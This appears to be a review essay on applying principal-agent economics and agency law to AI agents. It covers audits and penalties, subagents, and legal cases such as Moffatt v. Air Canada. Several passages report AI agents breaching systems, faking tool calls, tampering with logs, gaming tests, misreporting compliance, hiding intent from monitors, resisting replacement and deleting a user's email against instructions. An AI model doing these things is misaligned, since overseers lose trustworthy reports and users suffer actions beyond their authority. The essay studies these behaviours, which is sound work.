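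The developer could instead raise the penalty. At 500, auditing 2% of cases would be enough if the evidence always survived. A human agent cannot pay more than he owns and would refuse a job with ruinous fines, which limits the fines an employer can set. A developer writes the reward function and can set any penalty it likes. In this respect punishment works better on software than on people, contrary to the usual view that it works only on people.

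An agent that understands the audit may also try to defeat it. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) finds that rare audits deter every type of agent in its model if the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot learn in advance which cases the auditor will pick, and the penalty can be large enough. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer must make violations less rewarding or concealment harder, and heavier auditing leads any agents that remain undeterred to hide their violations better.

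An auditor may therefore catch fewer violators because violators have become better at concealment. Market Business News makes this point in its summary of the paper and notes that the result is a theoretical prediction that the paper does not test with a new experiment.

One of their remedies is to give an agent credit for stopping. Suppose a task has no legitimate solution, and the agent scores 10 for an apparent success and 0 if it stops or if an auditor catches it cheating. It risks nothing by cheating, so only an audit of every case would deter it. If it instead scores 6 for reporting that it cannot do the task, cheating gains it 4 points if it isn't caught and loses it 6 if it is, so auditing 40% of cases is enough. The developer must then make sure that the agent does not report every difficult task as impossible.

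Gans and Holden apply their conditions to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the answer strings they found. Many already had the answers by unauthorised means, but a published description of the test led them to expect a check on their methods, so they went on attacking other systems to find ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader ran no such check. The prospect of an audit changed the agents' behaviour, as the theory requires, but much of the change was an attempt to conceal their methods. The incident fits the model well, but it is not an independent test because Gans and Holden wrote the paper with it in mind.

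*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that at least 20% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. The transcripts were local logs rather than the authoritative record, so the attempts did not destroy the evidence.

The same paper describes a laboratory test of coding agents, including GPT-5.6, in which the researchers kept a log of actions that the agents could not alter. Some agents broke the rules by writing code that handled the test cases specially instead of solving the problem. 22% of the agents' reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of the solutions disguised the special case as a general rule. An auditor who relied on the reports would have missed much of this.

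Shin found something similar with human auditors. Nine people read only what the models had written, and their majority verdict failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed instructions. Automatic scoring of the tool-call logs was right at least 95% of the time. Shin claims to prove that no reader of the text, human or machine, could reliably do better than the nine people did. But the proof assumes that whatever the text fails to predict about behaviour is statistically independent of the text, which is close to assuming the conclusion. In a preliminary trial, language models judging the same text were right between 40% and 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing, so the text contained some information, though far less than the logs.

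Becker's condition also assumes that the agent knows the odds. A burglar can consider them before his first burglary, but a model in training learns them mainly from its own scored attempts. With a penalty of 500 and audits of 2% of cases, an average run of fifty violations brings 49 gains of 10 and one net loss of 490. These cancel out, but a model that escaped audit for its first hundred attempts would have learned that violations are rewarded. Rare audits with enormous penalties may therefore save less in training than in theory. Penalties can also teach a model the wrong behavior. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues that found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent. This is close to what Gans and Holden predict for agents that an audit does not deter.

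### Programs that delegate to other programs

Many AI systems have subagents that report to a supervising agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that economists' models apply to such a system if the subagents have information that the supervisor lacks and goals that differ from the principal's.

The paper argues that reading subagents' logs does not solve the supervisor's problem, because checking intermediate work takes considerable resources and a subagent may shape what it reveals. It defends the second condition with recent simulations in which models acted against their instructions, for example when they learned that they were about to be replaced. Designers of earlier multi-agent systems assumed instead that all the programs shared the goal their developer gave them, in which case the second condition would fail. If acting against instructions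 turns out to be rare outside simulations, the first condition will still hold, but the case for treating subagents as strategic will be much weaker.

The paper illustrates the remedy with a gold mine. The owner cannot see whether a worker digs hard. Hard work produces a $2,000 find two times in three and a $500 find otherwise, and idling reverses the odds. If the worker's pay does not depend on what he finds, he idles, and the owner averages $1,000. If she promises him $100 for a large find, he works hard, and she averages about $1,433 after paying him.

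This lesson does not apply directly to a subagent. A bonus is no use in directing a trained model, and a promise in its instructions is just more text, which may or may not change its behavior. The developer can apply the lesson by retraining the subagent with a better reward function, but the supervising agent usually cannot. It can still limit what the subagent can do, and Shin's results suggest that such limits can be effective. When he removed the batch tool, three models that had never read the files individually did so for 75% of the files on average, and two did so every time.

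In a 2026 framework for delegation, researchers at Google DeepMind adopt the stricter rule of delegating only what can be verified. In the washing machine example, the user would let the agent place the order, because she can check the receipt, and would judge the machine's reliability herself. She could then have the full 44.7, but would supply half of the effort herself. Holmström and Milgrom gave employers the related advice to put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another.

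The rule works only if the tasks can be separated. An agent that chooses which machine to order has already made a judgement about reliability, just as the robot that fetches the coffee cannot leave the safety of the people in the break room to somebody else. A user who followed the rule strictly would also keep the work she cannot judge, which is often the work she most needs help with. The rule is a design principle, and whether it lowers total agency costs depends on how much verification costs and how much useful work the user gives up.

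### Whose value the reward function should measure

The multitask calculation took the user's value as given. LaCroix argues that alignment can also fail through the choice of principal, when a system serves some of the people it affects at the expense of others. He treats this as separate from two other failures, a wrong objective and a lack of information among the people in charge about what the system does. Avoiding one failure does not guarantee avoiding the others, so a system could have a precise objective and be fully open to inspection and still work for the wrong people.

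LaCroix also shows how the failures can reinforce each other. Software that predicts crime from past arrests has a faulty objective, because arrests are a poor measure of crime. The data may not show how the police came to make those arrests, which makes the fault harder to see. And the neighbourhoods most affected have the least opportunity to correct it. He concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, in which institutions must keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. His account classifies failures, so an experiment could not confirm or refute it, but it identifies something that the formal models leave out.

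In the washing machine example, suppose the deployer earns commission on completed orders and does not care whether the machines last, so the job is worth 10√t1 to it. Rewarding orders alone gives the deployer 31.6, the most it could get from 10 units of effort. An even split of effort would raise the user's value from 31.6 to 44.7 but cut the deployer's to 22.4. The deployer therefore does best under the reward function that was a mistake from the user's point of view. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reach the same difficulty through welfare economics, where any rule for combining people's interests needs a collective judgement about which values to pursue and will leave some people's values unserved. Holmström and Milgrom's model can be used to calculate what the user and the deployer would each lose under a given reward function, but not to decide which of them should choose it.

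## The view that agency law supplies workable rules for AI agents

Developers train and audit AI agents to prevent bad decisions, but some happen anyway, and courts have to settle the resulting disputes, often after a seller has shipped the goods and wants his money. Judges have settled such disputes about human agents for centuries by asking what the principal said, what the seller could reasonably believe and what each of them did next. The best reason to start from agency law now is that judges can ask the same questions when the agent is a program, without first deciding whether it has motives or responds to incentives.

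People who hold this view differ on how literally to apply the law. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, wants judges to extend agency law to AI agents case by case. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would rather have engineers build software that achieves the law's purposes.

### A $900 order under a $500 limit

Suppose a café owner tells her purchasing agent to spend at most $500 on coffee beans. The agent orders $900 worth from a roaster who does not know about the limit. If the agent is a person, three rules in the Restatement of Agency determine whether the owner must pay.

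The agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from the owner's words or conduct, that she wants him to do it. This includes implied authority for steps she did not mention, such as paying for delivery. If she clearly set a limit of $500, he could not reasonably believe that she wanted him to spend $900, so under this rule alone she would owe the roaster nothing.

Under apparent authority, the owner must pay if the roaster reasonably believed that the agent had authority to place the order and that belief came from something she did. For example, if she named the agent as her buyer when she opened an account and then paid for earlier orders of $800, she owes the $900, and her private limit is no defence. But if the roaster had only the agent's claim to be buying for the café, she owes nothing, because agents cannot create apparent authority by claiming it. An order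 for $90,000 would probably fail too, since no roaster could reasonably think a small café wanted that many beans.

The owner could easily have told the roaster about her limit, but he had no way to discover it himself. Desai and Riedl add that if the law always favoured principals, they could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest, so sellers could never rely on an agent.

Ratification depends on what the owner does once she learns of the order. If she knows the price and serves the beans to her customers, she ratifies the order and must pay as if she had authorised it from the start. She cannot accept $500 worth and reject the rest unless the roaster agrees. She must normally know the important facts to ratify, but a court may hold her to the order if she knew she hadn't read the invoice and used the beans anyway.

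A human agent is also liable for what he did. If the owner has to pay the roaster because the agent had apparent authority, she can recover her loss from him. If she owes nothing, the roaster can claim against the agent, because someone who acts for another implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so. Neither claim works against a program, which has no money, so the rules still settle the dispute between the owner and the roaster but leave the loser with no one else to pursue.

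A court that refused to call software a legal agent could still reach much the same result by treating the order as the owner's, because she gave the program access to her account and the roaster reasonably believed the order was hers.

### Electronic agents in contract statutes

American legislators have already removed one obstacle to such contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each one. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they did or read the terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would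 bind.

The roaster therefore cannot lose merely because nobody at the café saw the order. However, neither statute specifies whether a $900 order is attributable to an owner who set a $500 limit. The drafters' comments on the 1999 Act describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. On that reading, the owner pays, and her limit matters only in a later dispute with whoever supplied the software. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but they foresaw that AI might produce more autonomous ones and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

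The Act also lets an individual undo a mistake she makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the program gave her no chance to correct it. This helps a customer who types 100 instead of 10, but not the café owner, whose own program made the mistake.

### What the early cases decided

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, set out elsewhere on the same site, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

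Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives. As Desai and Riedl note, it also suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected both arguments and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused the customer a loss when he reasonably relied on the answer.

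The decision therefore rested on Air Canada's carelessness rather than on apparent authority, under which the café owner must pay for the beans however careful she was. The chatbot also only answered a question and did not buy anything. Other courts need not follow a small-claims decision, but this one suggests that a firm will struggle to blame its own software.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) shows a similar pattern. Two New York lawyers filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) traces the delegation from the client to his law firm, then to the lawyers and finally to ChatGPT. The judge penalised the lawyers and their firm, while OpenAI bore no responsibility. The lawyers had their own duty to give the court accurate information, so the judge did not need to treat ChatGPT as anybody's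 agent. Both cases are good evidence that courts can hold someone responsible under existing law, but weaker evidence that agency law is the basis for doing so.

Some legislators have since barred Air Canada's second argument. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports that a California statute now prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not determine whether the user, the deployer or the developer is liable. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes that question as unsettled in the United States and predicts that courts will draw on agency law, product liability and contracts.

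### Limits built into software

Desai and Riedl read agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers can satisfy in their own way. They do not ask courts to treat programs as legal agents. Their main tool is the application programming interface (API), the fixed format in which one program sends requests that another can reject. If an AI agent tries to spend $900, for example, either the shop's software or the bank's can reject the purchase.

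They describe several safeguards that online shops and banks already use:

| Mechanism | Effect on an AI agent | Concern in agency law |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and credit limits | The bank declines a payment above the limit | Obedience, or staying within authority |
| Authentication | The seller checks whose account is paying | The third party's need to know the principal and whether she can pay |
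| Confirmations and alerts | The user learns of a purchase at once | Disclosure to the principal |
| Chargebacks | The user can contest a payment afterwards | Remedies for unauthorised acts |
| Refusal of service | Sellers can block an agent that causes too many returns | The discipline that dismissal or a bad reputation provides |

To test these safeguards, they imagine a historian who asks an AI agent to acquire any work on an obscure biological theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book whose price two sellers' pricing programs have raised to $24 million, as happened on Amazon in 2011 with a book about flies. When the agent tries to buy it, the historian's card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit.

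This example is easier than most because almost nobody has $24 million of credit, but the café owner's bank would probably approve $900. If she has only typed the $500 limit into her instructions, she depends on the program to follow them. If she has given the agent a payment card capped at $500, the order fails before the roaster ships anything, and no dispute over apparent authority arises. Desai and Riedl are right that software can be stricter than law for limits that she can state as a number and set outside the program.

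Chargebacks depend partly on agency law. A federal statute limits an American cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But the statute treats a use as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A customer who has given her card details to an AI agent may therefore have to argue about apparent authority with her bank instead of the seller.

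The law also gives human agents a reason to reveal whom they work for. An agent who conceals that he has a principal, or admits it but won't name her, becomes a party to the contract himself. A program cannot be a party, so it has no such reason. Authentication identifies the payer to the seller but doesn't necessarily show that an AI agent is doing the shopping. Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents to disclose this, although they note, crediting DeMott, that agency law encourages disclosure without requiring it.

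Some sellers already insist on knowing whether they are dealing with an AI agent. In March 2026 a court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, whose browser had been shopping on Amazon's site while concealing that an AI agent was at work. Desai and Riedl take the dispute as a sign that websites will want to control which agents they admit. But Amazon has its own shopping agent, so it may have commercial reasons to exclude a rival's. A seller's power to refuse agents will therefore not always protect the buyer.

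The safeguards work best when another party checks the request and would lose something by approving it. They do much less inside the user's own accounts. OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that runs on the user's computer, can carry out any command the user could type. When a security researcher at Meta used it on her email, it deleted messages, ignoring her instructions about archiving. An email service has no obvious reason to refuse a deletion that seems to come from the account's owner.

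The safeguards also do not secure loyalty. A bank will approve a $350 payment for a record player even if an identical one costs $300 elsewhere. Desai and Riedl accept this, and they want developers to add lessons from agency law, including loyalty, to training.

### Adapting the law case by case

Ball would rely on judges more than engineers to develop rules for AI agents. In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, published in Hyperdimensional, he argues that nobody could design a full set of rules in advance, because nobody can foresee all the disputes. Judges have built agency law by deciding individual disputes, so he would let them keep adapting it. Lee also prefers reworking agency law to abandoning it, despite thinking that it currently handles the developer's role badly.

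Under what Ball calls a "tool-based agency law framework", users would be responsible for what their AI agents do, including crimes the agents commit on their behalf, unless an agent "wildly violates" the scope of its "employment". The developer's user agreement and the user's prompts would define that scope, perhaps together with the developer's hidden instructions to the model. Disputes could go to arbitration, with an appeal to the civil courts, or directly to those courts. Ball, who calls the proposal speculative, gives the example of a model asked to book a flight. Kidnapping an airline executive's son to get a ticket would clearly be outside the model's scope, but Ball leaves ordinary mistakes about budgets, dates and airlines to the courts.

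The café owner would find it hard to predict her position under this rule, because spending $900 instead of $500 is a serious mistake but perhaps not a wild one. Ball's exception also doesn't distinguish the roaster's claim against the owner from the owner's claim against the software's developer, which agency law treats as separate disputes. If a wild violation defeated the roaster's claim, he would bear a loss he could not have prevented. If it only gave the owner a claim against the developer, the exception would make more sense, but the developer would write the user agreement that helps decide whether it has to pay. Desai and Riedl expect such agreements to disclaim perfect performance, as software contracts usually do.

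Gabison and Xian consider what happens when one AI agent passes work to others. Suppose the café's agent asks a second company's agent to find a supplier, which uses a third company's agent to place the order. If the first agent chooses badly, they think courts are more likely to ask whether the principal supervised it properly than whether she was careless in selecting it. The law requires closer supervision when the risk is greater, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials would need more than one that books a holiday.

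They argue that liability for the coordinating agent alone would give nobody a reason to improve the agents beneath it. This seems too strong, because a company that had to pay for its subcontractors' mistakes could switch to better ones or demand compensation. Its leverage would be weak, though, if it could not tell which agent had caused the loss. Courts have the same difficulty. They can divide a loss by each party's contribution, but the shares are hard to estimate. When they cannot separate the causes, they may hold each party liable for the whole loss.

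The result also depends on whether a court classifies the software as a product or a service. The maker of a defective product is usually liable even if it took care, whereas a customer who complains about a service usually has to prove carelessness. Gabison and Xian therefore advise companies to agree in their contracts who bears which losses, once legislators and courts have clarified the default rules. This advice suits companies that have agreed to work together, but it helps the café owner less if her agent picks a helper mid-job from a company that has no contract with anyone in the chain.

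### Vague instructions

Few instructions are as precise as a spending limit. Principals leave most of what they want unsaid, and courts use implied authority to fill the gaps. In *Castillo v. Case Farms* (1999), a federal court in Texas held that an agent with authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant could also arrange their housing and transport. The employer did not have to mention either, because recruiting workers would achieve little if they had nowhere to live.

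Desai and Riedl give a smaller example, in which a manager tells her assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, then picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He can send it for $75, $100 or $150, and he chooses the most expensive courier. They conclude that he probably had the authority to do so, since the job was urgent, the courier was a common choice and she had set no limit. In *AI Agents and the Law*, they consider an assistant who spends $150 despite a $100 limit. If the extra spending exceeds his authority, he must pay the $50 difference himself.

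Part of this test still works for an AI agent. Under the Restatement, an agent lacks authority if it did not believe that the principal consented, or could not reasonably have believed it. A court may be unable to say what a program believes, but it can ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions and information would have concluded. The court may have better evidence than usual, because the software can keep the exact instructions and every page the agent retrieved.

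However, the agent may have too little information to reach the right answer. An assistant who has worked in the same office for five years knows whether his manager minds paying for the best courier. An AI agent may have only a one-sentence instruction, and a choice that is reasonable given that instruction could still be wrong for the principal. DeMott wrote in 2007 that only the principal can judge how best to pursue her own interests. Desai and Riedl therefore want developers to study when an agent should ask about the scope of its authority or seek confirmation before acting.

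OpenAI's Operator bought a *Washington Post* reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and delivery. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any significant or irreversible action, but the reporter said it did not consult him. Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy eggs during a shortage, and it pays the same price. A court could find that she authorised the purchase, since she wanted eggs, set no limit and got them at the going price. It could also find that no sensible shopper would want an agent to pay so much without asking her first. In that case, a human assistant would owe her the excess, but an AI agent has no money to pay it, so she would need a refund from the shop or a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

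## The view that the comparison with human agents misleads

Whatever a court decides about the expensive eggs, a person or a company will bear the loss, because the program has no money. Some critics conclude that lawyers should study those people and companies directly. They argue that calling the program an agent adds little and may lead users to trust it as they would someone who owed them a duty.

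*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper whose anonymous authors submitted it to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, makes this case at length. It lists four common misconceptions:

- An AI agent is my agent. The software talks like an assistant and companies market it as one, but it cannot hold legal duties. If the user has a legal agent at all, it is the company that supplies the software.
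- An AI agent is more loyal than a person. A program has no self-interest to tempt it, but it follows rules from several parties at once.
- Applying agency law will make AI agents loyal. The threat of a lawsuit changes how people behave. It doesn't change a model unless somebody at the company changes the model.
- AI agents owe the same duties as human agents. Companies can narrow those duties in their terms of service, and most of the fields in which AI agents work have no licensing rules.

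Much the same software can also put its user in different legal positions. A traveller who asks ChatGPT to research the cheapest flights has no agent, because the program does nothing that affects her legal position towards anyone else. If she tells an airline's AI agent to book her a seat, she is the airline's customer, on the other side of the deal from the AI agent. The paper's main example is an invented literary agency, LitAI, which uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The author's legal agent, if there is one, is LitAI rather than the software.

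This is a useful warning to users, but a weaker objection to the scholars the paper criticises for using agency law, since neither Kolt nor Desai and Riedl claim that a program is a legal agent.

### Loyalty to several parties

*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that a language model has no self-interest for agency law to restrain (a disputed point) and that its behaviour always comes from rules that other people impose. Those rules come from the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the firm that builds a product on it and the user. Developers' instructions override the user's for safety and security reasons. The paper calls this arrangement "polyadic" because many parties share control, and concludes that none of them can have the model's undivided loyalty.

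The paper also opposes software that obeys only the user. Suppose a seller tells her estate agent to describe her house as well maintained, although he knows it has a crack. A human agent would probably refuse, because he could lose his licence and the buyers could sue him, but software without safety rules would write the false description.

But agency law has never required that kind of loyalty. A human agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions, so an estate agent who refuses to hide the crack is not being disloyal. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want developers to design AI agents that likewise refuse illegal orders, even from their principals. A developer's rule against fraud therefore does not divide an agent's loyalty in any legally relevant sense. Solicitors also work under professional rules and their firm's policies, and they still owe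 each client loyalty.

The argument is much stronger when a company's rules serve its own profit. LitAI might instruct its software to favour its partner publishers, even when another publisher would pay the author more. *Agents Aren't Agents* itself treats this as an ordinary breach of loyalty by LitAI, which might have to give up its referral payments, compensate the author and forfeit its fee. Agency law can therefore handle the case, provided LitAI is the author's legal agent and she finds out about the instruction.

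LitAI could also try to contract out of the duty. The paper argues that American courts generally let the parties modify fiduciary duties if the principal consents, and that users of large platforms consent without any real power to bargain. The American Law Institute's rules are stricter and do not recognize a general waiver of loyalty, but they do not bind courts. LitAI may not need a waiver anyway, because a clause limiting its liability to one month's subscription would make a lawsuit pointless even with the duty in place.

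Eliza Mik raises a more basic doubt in her Jotwell review of Kolt's article. She asks whether lawyers can speak of loyalty and conflicts of interest in software, or whether they really mean badly defined objectives, sloppy prompts and bad programming.

Her vocabulary is better for many failures. If the agent buying a washing machine mistakes inches for centimetres, nobody has betrayed the user, who needs better software. But suppose the price-comparison firm tells the agent to prefer shops that pay commission, and the agent does so. The firm has specified what it wanted and the program works, yet the user has lost something that a duty of loyalty would protect. "Loyalty" means more than good specification here, because an engineer cannot write a good specification without knowing whose interests it should serve. The word describes what the firm owes the user, not a quality of the software.

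### A person who can consent

The Restatement's definition requires an agent to be a person who consents, and *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that a program cannot form agreements, hold property or lose a licence. A developer can program it to act dutifully, but that does not give it a legal duty.

Calling the software LitAI's subagent does not help either. A subagent must be personally liable to the author and must put her interests ahead of LitAI's, and the software can do neither reliably. The paper adds that even if legislators made AI agents legal persons, the trainer, the host and the user would still share control of them.

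Kolt avoids this obstacle by saying that he uses agency law only as an "analytic lens". Other scholars have used agency law this way. In 2003, for example, Jill Fisch and Hillary Sale proposed treating securities analysts as "quasi-agents" to rethink how the law regulates them. The disclaimer is a good answer to the charge that Kolt misreads the Restatement, but it also limits what he can conclude. An analogy gives a disappointed user no claim in court, so Kolt has to defend the liability rules he recommends on their own merits.

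Some scholars think the Restatement is wrong about software, or soon will be. Kolt notes that the Restatement cites only one article to support its comment on computer programs and omits earlier work that took the opposing view. Matthew Scherer argues that, under agency law, agents are already expected to use discretion and sometimes to act against their instructions. Following Samir Chopra and Laurence White, Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law to a program might grow stronger as the program becomes more autonomous.

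Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that agency law is least useful when software has escaped its user's control, because a principal is not liable for acts outside the agent's authority. His objection is the harder one to answer, since more autonomy would strengthen the comparison with human agents but also leave more victims with no one to sue.

Lawmakers could also give software duties without making it a person. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* defends doing so in some cases. It accepts that a legal fiction, in which lawyers reason as if the software had duties, would be easier to introduce because it needs neither personhood nor a new legal category. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) likewise separates a program's legal status from how to attribute its conduct. Under these proposals, lawmakers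 could avoid the consent requirement, but a solvent person or company would still have to pay when the software breaches its duty.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, call AI programs "agents" without looking for a mind in them. Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. An American politician who sues over a false statement, for example, must show that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin hold that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a company might escape liability by giving a program work that an employee used to do.

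Courts already have two ways of judging people whose thoughts they cannot see. They can ascribe an intention, which for a program would mean presuming that it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they can ignore intention and apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care. Under both methods, the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program are responsible for it. They should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software. A company that uses AI for a fiduciary's work must therefore still meet the fiduciary's higher standard.

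Suppose a user asks a chatbot to list a neighbour's crimes, and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin would compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist, because nobody can say what it knew. They would ask whether the companies behind it chose the training data carefully, tested the model and filtered its output. A user who published the list without checking it would be responsible for her own carelessness.

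This can make a company liable for a chatbot's statement when a newspaper that printed the same words would not be. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that the law considers people's states of mind because strict rules would frighten some speakers into silence, whereas a program has no liberty to lose and no fear of lawsuits. But the program's developer does fear lawsuits, and might stop the model from discussing politicians at all. They reply that the law does not protect a malicious speaker merely because other people want to listen. This reply is convincing for deliberate lies, but less so for the accurate answers that a cautious developer would block along with the false ones.

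Gervais and Nay would keep intention in the law. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular rule.

Reasonable care also covers only part of what a principal wants. Even if a company took every sensible precaution, its agent could still choose a washing machine that the user would have rejected. She would then bear a residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense, but she would probably have no legal claim.

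### Finding a human who can answer

Shruti Rajagopalan thinks the debate about legal status is the wrong one. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution published, she argues that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), the modern corporation, the Hindu idol, the Islamic endowment called a waqf, and the river. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. A temple's idol can own land, but a human manager looks after the land and can be taken to court over it.

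AI agents reverse this arrangement because they act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human who must answer for them. Rajagopalan tests five bodies of law: agency, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. She applies each to agents that one firm builds and runs, agents whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. All five fail for the same reason when applied to the third group.

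On this account, the legal status of LitAI's software hardly matters as long as LitAI has directors and a bank account. If someone had released the software anonymously and disappeared, making it a legal person would give an injured publisher little more than a defendant to name in a lawsuit.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) is more hopeful about legal status. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart, so legislators could create a limited "individual" that can make contracts and be sanctioned. Legislators could meet Rajagopalan's objection by requiring each such individual to have money and a human representative, but those requirements would do more to answer the objection than the legal status itself.

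*Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, a 2026 essay by Pearson and a co-author, considers what to do when there is no human to find. The creator may have died or may live beyond the reach of other countries' courts. The essay explores making such agents hold assets that they could lose. This would work only if the agent kept a stable identity, valued money and had assets that a court could seize. The identity condition is especially hard to meet because an agent is a loop of code that calls a model, and the same code can call several models, so the part that loses the money may not be the part that made the decision. The essay presents the idea as a thought experiment and does not recommend it.

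### Legal traditions other than the common law

Rajagopalan's use of Roman, Hindu and Islamic examples is unusual in this literature. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found that the discussion of principals and agents relies heavily on the common law. That discussion leaves out religious law, customary law and the civil law common in Europe, Latin America and francophone Africa.

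The complaint is partly fair, but 21 papers found with search terms such as "agentic AI governance" cannot show what lawyers elsewhere have written in their own languages. Raji and Bashir also do not say how another legal tradition would change the analysis. German law offers one possibility, since it separates a representative's power to bind someone from the contract that sets out what the representative owes that person. A German lawyer might naturally ask whether an AI agent's order binds the café owner without asking whether the software owes her loyalty.

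The economic theory depends much less on the legal system. A landlord in Lyon has as much trouble monitoring her letting manager as a landlord in London does, although her legal remedies may differ.

### What the critics would put in place of agency duties

Mik would treat AI agents as software, and thinks they should not operate for now without continuing human supervision. She asks whether people who hand their payment details to unpredictable programs deserve protection. Raji and Bashir do not propose a replacement for agency duties, but they point to the framework Singapore published in January 2026. Under it, organisations should limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, install technical controls and help users to act responsibly. Raji and Bashir want international bodies and people from outside the richer countries to help develop whatever follows.

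*Agents Aren't Agents* also does not offer a full design, but its reasoning implies that the provider should be liable for everything its software does, as if the provider had acted itself. The paper contrasts AI services with occupations in which a contract cannot remove the agent's obligations. California, for example, requires talent agencies to hold a licence and forbids them to split fees with employers. A similar law for LitAI could ban payments from publishers, whatever its terms of service said. The paper warns that companies may respond to liability by discarding logs or splitting a system between jurisdictions, so such a law would probably also need record-keeping rules.

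Ayres and Balkin propose that the law require reasonable precautions and, in copyright, reward companies that take them. Under their "safe harbour", a developer could defend its use of copyrighted work as fair use if it had taken specified steps to reduce copying. These might include filtering out text that closely matches the training material and removing content when the owner asks. Courts would no longer have to examine every output separately, but writers whose work got past a reasonable filter would have no claim.

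Rajagopalan would rely on the registration system described earlier. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) also considers registering and identifying autonomous agents. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a register modelled partly on those for companies and securities, and argues that tort, contract and agency law cannot close the gap alone.

Rajagopalan models her method of enforcement on maritime law. As Pearson quotes her, an agent that could not show a registration would be like a "stateless vessel", presumed unlawful, and any compliant provider could refuse to serve it. Pearson replies that some agents would run on privately owned hardware or use stolen credentials, so the register would mostly cover agents that were already law-abiding. The register could still make unregistered agents more expensive to run, because every agent needs computing power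 and most of it comes from companies that a government can regulate.

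## Do AI agents have aims of their own, or do they only make mistakes?

Economists developed agency theory to explain the behavior of people who understand what the principal wants but prefer something else. When an AI agent buys a bad washing machine, the user can't tell from the machine whether the agent had a different aim or made a mistake. She needs to know, because a penalty that might restrain a disloyal agent won't correct an incompetent one.

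In this section, an aim is an outcome that a system steers towards in varied circumstances and keeps pursuing despite obstacles. A system could have an aim without being conscious.

### Four causes of one bad purchase

Suppose the washing machine breaks down after eight months and nobody can repair it. At least four things could have gone wrong:

| Cause | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent confused two model numbers and would probably have got them right on another try | Repeat the task, or check the order before it goes through |
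| Misread instruction | It treated delivery by Friday as essential, when the user would happily have waited for a better machine | Clearer instructions, or an agent that asks |
| Flawed training objective | The developer rewarded completed orders and could not reward reliability, as in the multitask model | A better reward function and retraining |
| An aim of the agent's own | Training left the model set on saving electricity, so it chose the most efficient machine and kept quiet about the repair record | Limits on what the agent can do, records it cannot alter, retraining and perhaps penalties |

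The user can deal with the first two causes herself, but only the developer can retrain the model. Retraining is harder for the fourth cause, because the developer must check that the model has dropped the aim rather than learned to hide it.

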